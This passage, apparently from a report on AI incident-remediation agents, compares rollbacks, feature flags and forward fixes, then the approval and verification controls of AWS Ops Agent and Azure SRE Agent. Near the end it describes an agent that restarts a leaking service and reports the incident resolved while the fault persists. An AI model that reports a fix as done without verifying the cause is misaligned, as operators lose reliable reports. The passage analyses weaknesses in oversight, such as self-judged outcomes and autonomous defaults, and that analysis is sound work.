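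In Elkan's cost rule, losing these fixes increases the harm of a false abort and reduces the benefit of undoing a harmful change. Health metrics may not show the loss, because a service that is missing a security patch can have an error rate of zero until somebody attacks it. Google Cloud notes more generally that a rollback may be safe in most conditions but not in every state of the system.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend relying heavily on feature flags, because a flag can switch off one piece of code and leave other changes in place. This works only if developers put the new code behind a flag before releasing it. AWS has an agent that can check for this, and in one example it identified new checkout prices without a flag as a problem. Flags also make testing harder, because twenty on-off flags allow more than a million combinations, too many for engineers to test. An untested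 combination can cause an outage, as happened when Cloudflare used an off-switch in December 2025.

The other option is a forward fix, a new change that corrects the fault. Google wants AI to write and deploy these fixes automatically. AWS describes a similar process in which one agent plans the repair, another edits the code, and a person only has to approve the edit before it goes live.

A forward fix keeps the other changes but usually needs a correct diagnosis, whereas a rollback can work without one. The fix is also a new change that needs monitoring, and users may still be without service while the agent writes and tests it.

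If a tested flag exists, switching it off is usually the best first step. Otherwise, a rollback makes sense if few changes have followed the faulty one. If many have, the safest forward fix is often a new version that leaves out only the faulty change, since that version contains little new code. Leaving it out is harder if later changes depend on it.

### Approval and verification at AWS and Azure

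Amazon and Microsoft sell agents that do similar work. Amazon renamed its AWS DevOps Agent to AWS Ops Agent in late 2026. The agent has been able to make changes on request since August 25, 2026 (AWS, *What's new*, 2026), but this ability is off by default. The agent proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and AWS says nothing runs until an operator approves.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested these limits. Each approval gives the agent temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. According to AWS's guide, which Takayama quotes, the agent refuses some operations, such as deletions, even if an operator approves them. These restrictions prevent damage but can also block a correct repair. In one test, Takayama broke a database connection by deleting a firewall rule.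 The agent's plan included adding a rule back, but it could not do so because AWS did not support that operation. In another test, the agent added a missing network route after Takayama approved it, and the application recovered.

Azure SRE Agent gives its operators more choice. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, an administrator approves each change to Azure infrastructure in Review mode, while in Autonomous mode the agent acts immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but its incident response plans use Autonomous mode by default, so an operator who keeps the default could give the agent more freedom than Microsoft advises. However, according to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent can't change anything until someone gives it write access.

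| | AI Operator | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | For critical operations | For every change | For infrastructure changes in Review mode |
| Checks before acting | Trial run, open incident, conflicting actions, risk | Safety of the action, list of supported operations | Permissions, locks on resources, blocked commands |
| Check after acting | Whether the alert has cleared | Whether the issue is resolved | Whether the fix worked |

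A person approves these agents' plans before a change, but the agents then report whether the plans worked, so the outcome may not be judged independently. AWS says its mitigation plans include steps for validating success and reverting changes. Neither company's documentation sets a standard waiting time or requires evidence from outside the system.

Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode, observing the agent for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of action that people consistently approve. A fault that occurs once a week could produce only four approvals in that time. Even if all four repairs worked, the true failure rate could be as high as 53%. Approvals also show only that people agreed with the plan, so operators should count how many repairs lasted.

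One of Microsoft's examples shows why. At 3:47 a.m., an alert shows that a service is using 94% of its memory. Memory use has been climbing since 1:30 with no recent releases, and the agent has a record of a restart resolving a similar problem. It restarts the service, sees memory use fall to 42%, and reports the incident as resolved. But a restart would lower memory use even if the service had a leak. If memory use had climbed from 42% to 94% since 1:30, the same leak would bring it back to 94% soon after 6 a.m.
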